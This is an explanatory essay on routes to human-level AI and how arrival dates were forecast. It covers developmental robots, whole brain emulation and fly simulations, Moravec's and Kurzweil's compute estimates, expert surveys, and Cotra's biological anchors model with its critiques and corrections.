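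Bieger and colleagues illustrated seven of the nine tutoring techniques with a simple program that learns by reward and keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. The program had to cross a grid of 225 squares or solve a six-cell sliding puzzle, and it reached perfect play in fewer steps when tutored. The researchers did not present these results as an experimental study. They also warned that extra rewards can backfire, as when a chess player who gets points for captures puts off a certain win to take more pieces.

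These researchers did not try the other two methods, explaining and sharing the work. Explanation is much faster than reward, as Turing had seen, but it works only on a learner that already understands language and knows enough to make sense of what it hears. Until a machine has language, its teachers therefore have to use the slow methods, and no robot of this period learned enough by those methods to have a conversation.

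In 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, with Stephan Bugaj, proposed using a virtual preschool instead of a robot. A program would control a character there, play with blocks and balls, and talk to human teachers who had characters of their own. Researchers would judge its development by the activities used with small children. Nothing breaks in a virtual preschool, and many copies of the program can attend at once. But the program can learn only about the physics that somebody has programmed, and virtual worlds at the time simulated string, cloth, sand and water poorly, though these take up much of a real child's day.

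### Why the robots stayed in infancy

Stefik and Price (2024), who favour the approach, judged in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* that the abilities of developmental AIs "so far do not surpass those of pre-toddler children". They describe a toddler who sees his father standing at a closet with his arms full and runs to open the door. The child has to work out what his father wants, why he can't manage it alone and what would help. According to Stefik and Price, existing systems do not get as far as communicating, so they never acquire the skills that children learn from other people.

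One possible reason is that robots are slow, fragile and expensive. The AIBO completed about one action a second, so it would have needed 34 days to collect three million examples, but its experiments lasted less than a day. A child has been awake for roughly 30 million seconds by its second birthday. Robots also rarely kept the same body for long. When Cog got a new head, it had to relearn its eye movements. The roboticist Jun Tani told Scientific American that a robot could not develop like a real child unless somebody looked after it like one, and no laboratory did that for years on end.

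Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that earlier attempts at general-purpose humanoids stalled partly because walking on two feet is difficult. That can't explain why Cog fell short of a toddler's level, since it never had legs. Programs without bodies could train day and night but didn't reach that level either, so faster practice alone didn't solve the problem.

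Weak learning methods account for more of the failure. In their experiments, Oudeyer and colleagues gave each group of experiences its own predictor, which only looked up the most similar example in its memory. They kept the predictors separate because a single network tends to overwrite old skills when it learns new ones. This protected the old skills, but it also meant that what the robot learned in one group could not improve its predictions in another, and development depends on such carry-over.

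The shortage of computing power was also severe. The first version of Cog's brain allowed for up to 256 processors, each with one megabyte of working memory, and a network with 100 billion parameters would take up nearly 800 times their combined memory. In 2012 it became clear that better hardware made old learning methods far more effective. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a type of network from the 1980s on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors, and beat every rival program at recognising objects by a wide margin. Object recognition was one of the toddler skills that Brooks had been aiming for, and the network got much closer to it without a body, curiosity or teaching in stages.

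Stefik and Price reply that such systems lack a child's experience. They cite a program from about 2015 that described a photograph of a bronze statue as a man riding a horse down a street. A child who has played with toy horses would know that the horse was not real. But later models, trained on many more pictures and much more text, can usually tell a statue from a real horse, so the mistake does not show that a machine needs a child's experience.

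It is harder to say whether the robots started with the wrong innate structure. Weng and colleagues wanted a general program with as little knowledge of particular tasks as possible, whereas Cog's designers followed the evidence that babies are born with a tendency to look at faces. Neither design produced a machine with a toddler's abilities. A fair test would give the same strong learning system different starting structures and a few years of experience with each. No laboratory had such a system before 2015, so these experiments could not show how much a child machine needs to have built in.

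## Copying minds and running them faster: brain emulation and the argument for replication

An adult human brain is already educated, so copying one into a computer would avoid the slow teaching that the robots needed. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out what would follow if engineers did this before anyone built human-level AI by other means.

Robin Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research before becoming an economist, compared brain emulation to porting, or moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can translate a program without understanding what the whole thing does. Similarly, engineers could copy a brain without a theory of intelligence. They would need a good model of each small unit, such as a cell or a synapse (the junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another), and a record of how the units in one person's brain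 connect. Hanson called the result an upload.

An upload needs no upbringing, so a copy can start work as soon as it exists. In Hanson's example, an upload who works as a contract lawyer agrees to be copied as long as the copy could earn enough to pay for its hardware and still find life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its own brain. Each copy can make the same decision, so copying continues until lawyers' wages fall to the lowest that any such upload will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one woman. But Hanson noted that copies of one person think alike, which is a handicap in creative work, and that an upload might lose the ability to learn after a few hundred years of experience.

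He also expected uploads to run faster than people. A body 7 millimetres tall is about 260 times shorter than a person and can move about 260 times as fast, so he imagined uploads of that size with brains sped up by the same factor. Such a mind would experience more than eight months in a day.

### The argument in steps

Fast minds could also design faster computers for themselves. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls it the "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose human-level machines need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and then move onto the new computers. The next doubling takes them two years as they experience it but only one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on:

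2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite after four years. Physical limits rule that out, as Chalmers notes, and manufacturing would slow the process much earlier. If each generation of chips takes six months to manufacture, however fast the designers think, generations can't arrive less than six months apart.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) lists benefits other than speed. The owner of an upload could save a copy while it is rested and motivated, and return to that copy whenever the current one tires. Copies that share a goal might cooperate without the rivalry that hampers human groups. If skills are stored in separable parts of a mind, one copy could learn a skill and pass it to the rest. But uploads may be harder to modify than designed AIs, which would make such transfers more difficult.

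In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two possible results. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system.

Put together, the argument for replication has five steps.

| Step | Does it need a human-level original? | Where it can fail |
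|---|---|---|
| 1. A mind can run as software | No | The brain may rely on something that computers cannot reproduce |
| 2. Anyone with the file and the hardware can copy it without repeating the training | No | Hardware may be scarce or expensive |
| 3. Copies can do human jobs in large numbers | Yes | The work may need bodies, or knowledge that the original lacks |
| 4. Better hardware makes each copy think faster | No | The computation may not divide among many processors |
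| 5. The copies design better hardware and better minds | Yes, at the level of a good researcher | Experiments and factories take calendar time |

Chalmers supports the first step by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that an emulation that behaves like a person is human-level AI. He sets aside whether it would be conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain uses quantum processes that no ordinary computer can compute. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes too. Human-level machines would then still be possible, but copying them might not be, because quantum mechanics rules out exactly copying an unknown quantum state.

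The fourth step runs into Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites because computers now gain power mostly by adding processors. If a share *f* of a task can run in parallel and the rest has to run in order, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With *f* = 0.9, a thousand processors finish the task less than ten times as fast as one. The same limit applies to a thousand copies working on a project if a tenth of the work consists of steps that must be done one after another. But the copies can take on a bigger project in the same time, because the parallel part usually grows with the size of the problem.

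The fifth step is harder for emulations than for other AI. As Chalmers points out, a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same person. Researchers would still have to discover how to improve it, although they could experiment on the emulation or have a large group of fast emulations work on the question.

### From a preserved brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom drew up an engineering plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop in Oxford. They distinguish a simulation, which reproduces some properties of a system, from an emulation, which reproduces all the relevant ones.

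In the first stage, scanning, a laboratory preserves a brain, cuts it into very thin slices and photographs each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A human brain takes up about 1.4 litres and contains roughly 10²¹ blocks of that size. At one byte per block, the images would fill a billion one-terabyte discs.

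Software then traces every fibre through the stack of slices and marks the synapses, producing a wiring map, or connectome. A brain 15 centimetres long yields three million slices, and if a few in a row are damaged, the software can join a fibre to the wrong neighbour.

The third stage turns the map into equations. In one of the simplest models, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, each neuron has a voltage *V* that changes at every time step:

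new V = λV + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here *s* is 1 if the neuron on the other side of a synapse has just fired and 0 otherwise, *w* is the strength of that synapse, and λ is a number slightly below 1 that makes the voltage leak away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *V* drops back to zero. Suppose the threshold is 1, and two inputs fire together at a neuron whose voltage is zero. The neuron fires if each synapse has a strength of 0.6, but not if each has a strength of 0.4. The wiring is the same in both cases, so a wiring map alone does not determine what a brain will do. Modellers can only roughly estimate strengths from the number and size of the synapses. To emulate learning, they also need a rule for how each *w* changes with experience.

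Finally, a computer runs the equations, along with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing body and world would take several hundred trillion operations a second, a small fraction of what simulating the brain would take.

### How much detail is enough

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much of the brain's detail the model has to include. These are some of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain running at normal speed.

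| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of each group | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion currents in small parts of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ |
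| Single molecules | Position and movement of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The figures in the last column are simple products. For electrophysiology, 10¹⁵ parts of cells times 1,000 operations times 10,000 time steps a second makes 10²². (The figure for spiking networks looks like a slip, since 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 steps a second make 10¹⁹.)

Most people at the workshop expected to need one of the three middle levels, the most demanding of which takes ten million times as much computing power as the least. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiology is enough, computers should be able to run a human emulation before the middle of the century. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, which is close to what the least demanding of the three levels requires but far below what the most demanding requires.

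A modeller can ignore the details below a given level only if those details matter just through their overall effect. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, because one can predict what a program will do without following the electric currents in the chip, but turbulent water does not. Nobody yet knows whether the brain has it, or at what level, and without it emulation might be impossible.

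The biologist Myers (2012) argues in *And everyone gets a robot pony* that copying a brain would require more detail than anyone could hope to record. He had prepared zebrafish brains for electron microscopy, and reports that chemical preservation takes hundreds of milliseconds, during which the cells start to degenerate. The fastest freezing methods preserve only the outermost few thousandths of a millimetre well. In his view, a copy would also need the state of every cell nucleus, the rare molecules in every synapse and the concentration of every ion, and no method records all of that.

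Part of his list is probably unnecessary. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and patients can still wake up with their memories, so long-term memory does not seem to depend on the exact positions of ions at one moment. The molecules that set the strength of synapses are a more serious problem. Electron microscopes show shape but little chemistry, and Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether anyone could infer the chemistry from the shape.

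### Simulated flies

Biologists have now mapped several small nervous systems completely. They finished mapping the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, and in 2024 a consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. The first complete map of a male fly's central nervous system followed on 3 September 2026. It covers 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), the project took ten years and required 44 person-years of checking by hand.

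In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, presented a simulation of a female fruit fly's brain in a simulated body, using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) says the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae without using recorded movements. It cannot form memories, because the model has no rule for changing the synapses.

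A group including Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus in Virginia has compared both the nerve activity and the behaviour of a simulated fly with those of living flies. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that the group linked each of the 96 leg muscles in a model body to the neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to sensory neurons. When the researchers prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns similar to those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

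McGill and his colleagues use machine learning to fill in some of what the map leaves out. In a 2024 study of the fly's visual system, they built a network with the wiring from the map, guessed that the circuit's job was to detect motion, and trained the network to do that job on videos. The activity of its neurons then matched recordings from real flies. This is good evidence that wiring narrows down how a circuit works. But the researchers had to know roughly what the circuit was for, and Hanson's porting was supposed to make that kind of understanding unnecessary. For most of the human brain, nobody could describe the job precisely enough to train a network to do it.

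After the release of the male map, programmers began connecting simulated flies to video games. One graduate student had a fly moving around in Minecraft within two days, with help from GPT-6 Astra. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked at the code behind several of these projects, found that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that flies have not been uploaded. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber made little use of what it saw, because its author had overtrained it on a single track.

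The simulations have reproduced walking, turning, grooming and some patterns of nerve activity, but not learning or the habits of an individual fly. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed testing for this by training an animal before scanning it and seeing whether the emulation still responds as trained. None of these projects ran this test.

Work on mice is further behind. In 2025 scientists from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex neuron by neuron on the Fugaku supercomputer, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. They simulated it only at rest and built it from pooled data about mouse brains, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. Researchers have mapped both the wiring and the responses of cells in only a portion of the mouse visual cortex, the Allen Institute's *How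 far are we from a human brain simulation* reports.

### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,200 times as many as a mouse brain and 620,000 times as many as the female fly's. If checking a map of a human brain took people as much time per neuron as checking the male fly's, it would take about 23 million person-years. A human map therefore depends on software that makes far fewer mistakes.

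*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts the cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping the neurons of a human brain would cost $86 billion.

Funding brain maps would solve only part of the problem. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* identifies experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of computers and algorithms, and notes that nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. It says faithful emulation is plausible within the decade for animals with fewer than a million neurons, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* adds that brain mapping is advancing faster than the ability to record activity from the mapped brains. It recommends learning to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules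 by studying small animals, in which researchers can collect both kinds of data. If this method also works for larger brains, a scan might be enough to emulate a mouse or a person. Otherwise, researchers would have to measure how living human neurons respond, on a scale that no current technique approaches.

### Fast chips and fast minds

Many arguments for very fast minds start from the speed of the components. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* points out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. At those rates, a chip that needed a thousand switching operations to imitate one firing would be at least 10,000 times as fast as a neuron.

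That compares one transistor with one neuron. The brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once, and a computer has to divide its operations among them. With perfect sharing, the speed of an emulation compared with a person is

speed = operations per second available ÷ operations per second needed at human speed

On a machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second, an emulation that needs 10¹⁸ operations for each second of thought runs at human speed, however fast the transistors switch. One that needs 10²² would take nearly three hours to simulate a second of thought. Adding processors helps until communication between them becomes the bottleneck. To run a thousand times faster than a person, a spiking model with 1,000 time steps per simulated second must finish each step in a microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to pass between two processors in a supercomputer.

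Myers objected that brain cells depend on precise timing, which speeding them up would disrupt. A commenter on his article replied that all the interactions are inside the simulation, so every delay shrinks by the same proportion. This is right about the brain itself, but Myers answered that the surroundings would have to speed up too, or the mind would in effect be in a sensory deprivation tank. A simulated office would be enough for an upload that does mathematics, but not for one that runs chemical experiments or negotiates with ordinary people. Hanson had accepted this point for the first uploads, and doubted that very high speeds would be worth their cost until uploads mostly worked with one another.

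### What brain research may produce first

Hanson's scenario requires emulation to arrive before human-level AI, but research towards emulation could produce human-level AI first. A scientist who discovers how the cortex learns can use the principle in a network of a new design, without scanning a brain. This has already happened on a small scale. The networks that transformed object recognition in 2012 owed their layered structure partly to studies of the cat's visual cortex. An AI built from such principles need not share human motives or weaknesses, so people could not rely on their rough knowledge of what a human mind is like, which is one attraction of emulation.

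As of late 2026, AI systems built without brain scans can prove theorems and do long programming tasks, while the most complete brain simulations are of flies and cannot learn. Emulation is therefore unlikely to produce the first human-level machine unless other AI research stalls for decades. The argument for replication still applies without emulation, because companies can copy a trained neural network and now run many instances of one model as a team.

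## How mid-century became the usual forecast, 1970 to 2020

A machine might match a brain's abilities without copying any particular brain, and it may need much less computing power than an emulation. In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, a robotics student at Stanford, tried to work out how much computing power such a machine would need. He had been programming a mainframe to see in three dimensions and found it far too slow to do so in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs.

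### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates and dates changed over three decades.

| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | The same | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
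| Mid-1980s | The retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | The retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

He chose the retina because scientists knew what it computes. As he explains in an excerpt from his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, it sends the brain about a million signals about edges and movement, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such signal, so matching the retina takes

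10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could reproduce that computing just as efficiently. Nobody could check the second assumption, because nobody knew what most of the brain computes.

Moravec postponed his date by more than forty years, mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine. His 1974 chart showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the price of a $3 billion computer would fall to $1,000 in about 32 years. Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ adds another ten years. Counting 42 years from 1984 gives 2026, close to the date he ended up with.

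Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to reach the necessary power in the 2020s, and by 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do some 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots capable of 10¹⁴ operations a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

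The inventor Ray Kurzweil took the same approach and reached a larger audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He still expected personal computers to reach that speed by about 2020, because he thought the rate of improvement would keep rising. He forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and that by 2045 machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humans combined.

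Both men estimated the computing power needed to *run* a mind. A graphics card that can run a language model would take centuries to train a leading one, so a forecast based only on the power needed to run a mind can be decades too early.

### Asking researchers for a date

A survey can produce a date without any theory of how to build the machine. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. According to Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 17 percent chose twenty years, 19 percent fifty years and 25 percent more than fifty. (The published percentages add up to only 62.)

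Researchers still had not settled on mid-century by 2006. At a conference at Dartmouth College that year, 123 participants estimated the earliest that machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen.

Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", avoiding the phrase "human-level", and defined it as intelligence that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine. These are the median answers.

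| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

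The overall median was 2040 largely because participants in the AGI conferences made up 42 percent of the replies. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The mean was later, at 2081, because a few respondents chose dates many centuries away. These figures leave out anyone who answered "never", which 4 percent did for the 50 percent date and 16.5 percent for the 90 percent date. Respondents also gave a median 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching this level, and a 75 percent chance within thirty years. Most therefore did not expect Good's intelligence explosion to be very fast.

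The survey also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6, faster hardware with 37.3 and large datasets with 35.5. The scaling route depends mainly on the last three. Whole brain emulation got 29.0 percent overall, but 46 percent at the AGI conferences and zero among the most-cited authors. Robotics got 4.1 percent. Nearly a third of respondents chose methods not yet known.

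Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches to human-level AI that people chose and the dates they gave for its arrival, so people probably did not derive their dates from a particular plan for building it.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. The survey used the stricter test, which covers every task and which they used again in 2023. The combined forecast gave machines a 50 percent chance of passing it within 45 years, or by 2061. For automating every occupation, the forecast was 122 years, or 2138. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it was 77 years later. People may think of software when they read "task" and of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation".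 In the 2023 survey the date for tasks was 14 years earlier, but a similar gap remained.

Past predictions were a further reason for caution. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to Turing's. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, and the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Forecasters who always expect it in about twenty years are not tracking progress. But people who expect AI in a century have less reason to publish a date, so published predictions leave many of them out. Surveys partly correct for this. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a date 37 years away, and the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave one 45 years away, both well beyond the 15-to-25-year range.

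### Putting a price on growing up

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra returned to comparisons with the brain and added the cost of training, which earlier comparisons had left out. She was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In a draft report, she estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could do this without matching people at everything.

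Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from several ways to count the computing that went into making a human mind. The smallest count covers one upbringing. If a brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ten times Moravec's last estimate, and takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach its most productive age, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra calls this the lifetime anchor. It estimates the computation needed for the developmental route. Raising Turing's child machine would take 10²⁴ FLOP if it ran on as much computing power as a brain and learned as efficiently as a child.

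The largest count, the evolution anchor, also includes the cost of producing the child. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's, which does about 10⁴ FLOP per second:

10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

That is how much computation it would take to find the child machine by natural selection, starting from the first neurons. Turing had expected an experimenter to be quicker than evolution, and Cotra agreed, because natural populations were probably much larger than the search required and an animal's survival is a noisy measure of how good its brain is. She still left the figure at 10⁴¹, partly because it omits whatever happened before neurons existed.

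The two anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between. For three of these, she assumed a neural network that does 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times as much as a brain, and worked out how many training examples a network of that size would need. The computation needed for training also depends on what she called the horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to measure whether a change has made the network better or worse. Results come immediately for a program that predicts the next word, but each one may take months for a program that learns to run scientific projects.

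In her short-horizon case an example lasts about half a minute. Her median of 10³¹ FLOP corresponds to some 3 × 10¹³ examples:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹

If each example lasts about nine hours, training takes at least a thousand times as much compute. If it lasts a year, training takes roughly a thousand times more again. Cotra called this horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains the central question using the example of writing an essay. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by repeating that step, so it may never need to train on whole essays. If research can be broken up in the same way, short horizons will be enough.

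The remaining estimate, the genome anchor, keeps the brain-sized computation but gives the network only 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. Cotra tested the idea by applying it to mice, whose genome is about as large as ours. The anchor implied that somebody could have spent about $2 million to train a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person does. Nobody had managed this despite several attempts, and she counted that as evidence against the anchor.

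She also raised the lifetime anchor a thousandfold, a factor she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing systems learned far less efficiently than children. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge that a machine would have to acquire. Finally, she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and gave less probability to values up to 10²⁷, because a company would already have trained a transformative model if so little computation were enough. This moved the median for the lifetime anchor to about 10²⁸.

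### From computing power to a year

To get dates, Cotra extended trends in spending, computing prices and algorithms. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, when a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the richest country's GDP, and the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three and a half years, up to a limit.

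Take the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2025 the largest run could afford 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶. By 2044 computing would be about 190 times cheaper, and spending would have risen about 430 times, to 1 percent of American GDP:

4 × 10²⁶ × 190 × 430 ≈ 3 × 10³¹ FLOP

By then, better algorithms would have cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000, also to 3 × 10³¹, so the model would become affordable. The same calculation gives a year for each of the other models.

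| Hypothesis | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight | Affordable from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2036 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2042 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2063 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2078 |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | After 2100 |

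Because growth is exponential, estimates that differ by a factor of ten trillion, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, give dates only fifty years apart. The middle of Cotra's weighting falls on the medium-horizon case. Her full calculation used a wide range for each hypothesis instead of a single figure, which pushed the date back somewhat. The research organisation Epoch AI reports the results as about an 8 percent chance before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her conservative assumptions gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040.

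So the anchors led to nearly the same date as the surveys. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Cotra chose the weights by judgement. Someone who gave the long-horizon case 45 percent and the medium-horizon case zero would get a date in the 2060s from the same table. She warned when she released the draft that the estimates were "very much in flux".

### Are these the right anchors?

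Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, rejected the whole method. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), explains that Yudkowsky thought the amount of computing the brain uses was a poor guide to what an artificial system would need. He expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation obsolete, probably by speeding up progress. Alexander adds that, if pressed for an anchor, Yudkowsky would have said that training would take somewhere between the computing used in a human childhood and that used in all of evolution. That covers nearly all of Cotra's range, so he objected mainly to drawing a median from it.

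Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report does not make. Cotra never said the first transformative AI would come from one enormous training run. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. If brute force would be enough by some year, a cleverer method could only make the date earlier.

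That argument depends on brute force working, and the evolution anchor doesn't reliably guarantee that it would. The anchor counts only the computation in animals' brains, but a project that repeated evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Karnofsky himself notes that, besides computing power, a developer would need a way to give a machine a huge number of tries at tasks such as scientific research.

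In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Steven Byrnes (2021) argues that the lifetime anchor deserves more attention. His argument assumes that the brain owes its intelligence to a learning algorithm unlike today's neural networks, and that researchers will eventually understand it. A machine that ran this algorithm would learn about as efficiently as a person, so the inefficiency of GPT-3 and AlphaStar would not indicate how much computation it would need. The fact that no company has trained such a machine would not count against the argument, because nobody has discovered the algorithm yet.

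Byrnes also thought that Cotra's thousandfold increase counted the same inefficiency twice, because the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second already converts neurons into computer operations. The computation needed could even be less than 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, if thirty neurons form a loop that only produces a regular wave, a programmer who understands this can replace a simulation of all thirty with a single line that calculates a sine. Byrnes found it plausible, which he defined as a chance of more than one in four, that training would cost less than $10 million and that a mature version would follow within ten years of the discovery.

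Cotra had explicitly set aside breakthroughs of this kind, and Byrnes said he did not fully believe his own assumptions. His argument is good evidence that a lack of computing power need not delay the developmental route for long once somebody finds the right learner. But it includes no date for that discovery, so it can't replace her forecast.

### The trend that went wrong

The largest known error in Cotra's model was in its estimate of algorithmic progress, the part she had studied least. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match the winning program of 2012 had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for a transformative model because researchers had been working directly on image recognition, and nobody could yet work directly on a transformative model.

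In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that algorithms for leading models improved by about 200 percent a year, against the 30 percent Cotra had assumed. He draws on John Crox's comparison of a later version of the Bio Anchors model with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra had been fairly close on spending and chip prices. But with faster algorithmic progress and longer training runs, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the predicted 3.6 times.

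GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, eleven orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon estimate. Closing that gap would take about twenty years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, or eleven years at 10.7 times a year. With the corrected growth rates, Crox's version of the model gives 2030. Cotra had already moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out that the model used a fixed rate of algorithmic progress, although that rate was one of the main unknowns. Using a range would have shown how much the forecast date depended on it. The corrected date still depends on the assumed requirement of about 10³⁴ FLOP, which growth data cannot test.

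### Training runs longer than a lifetime

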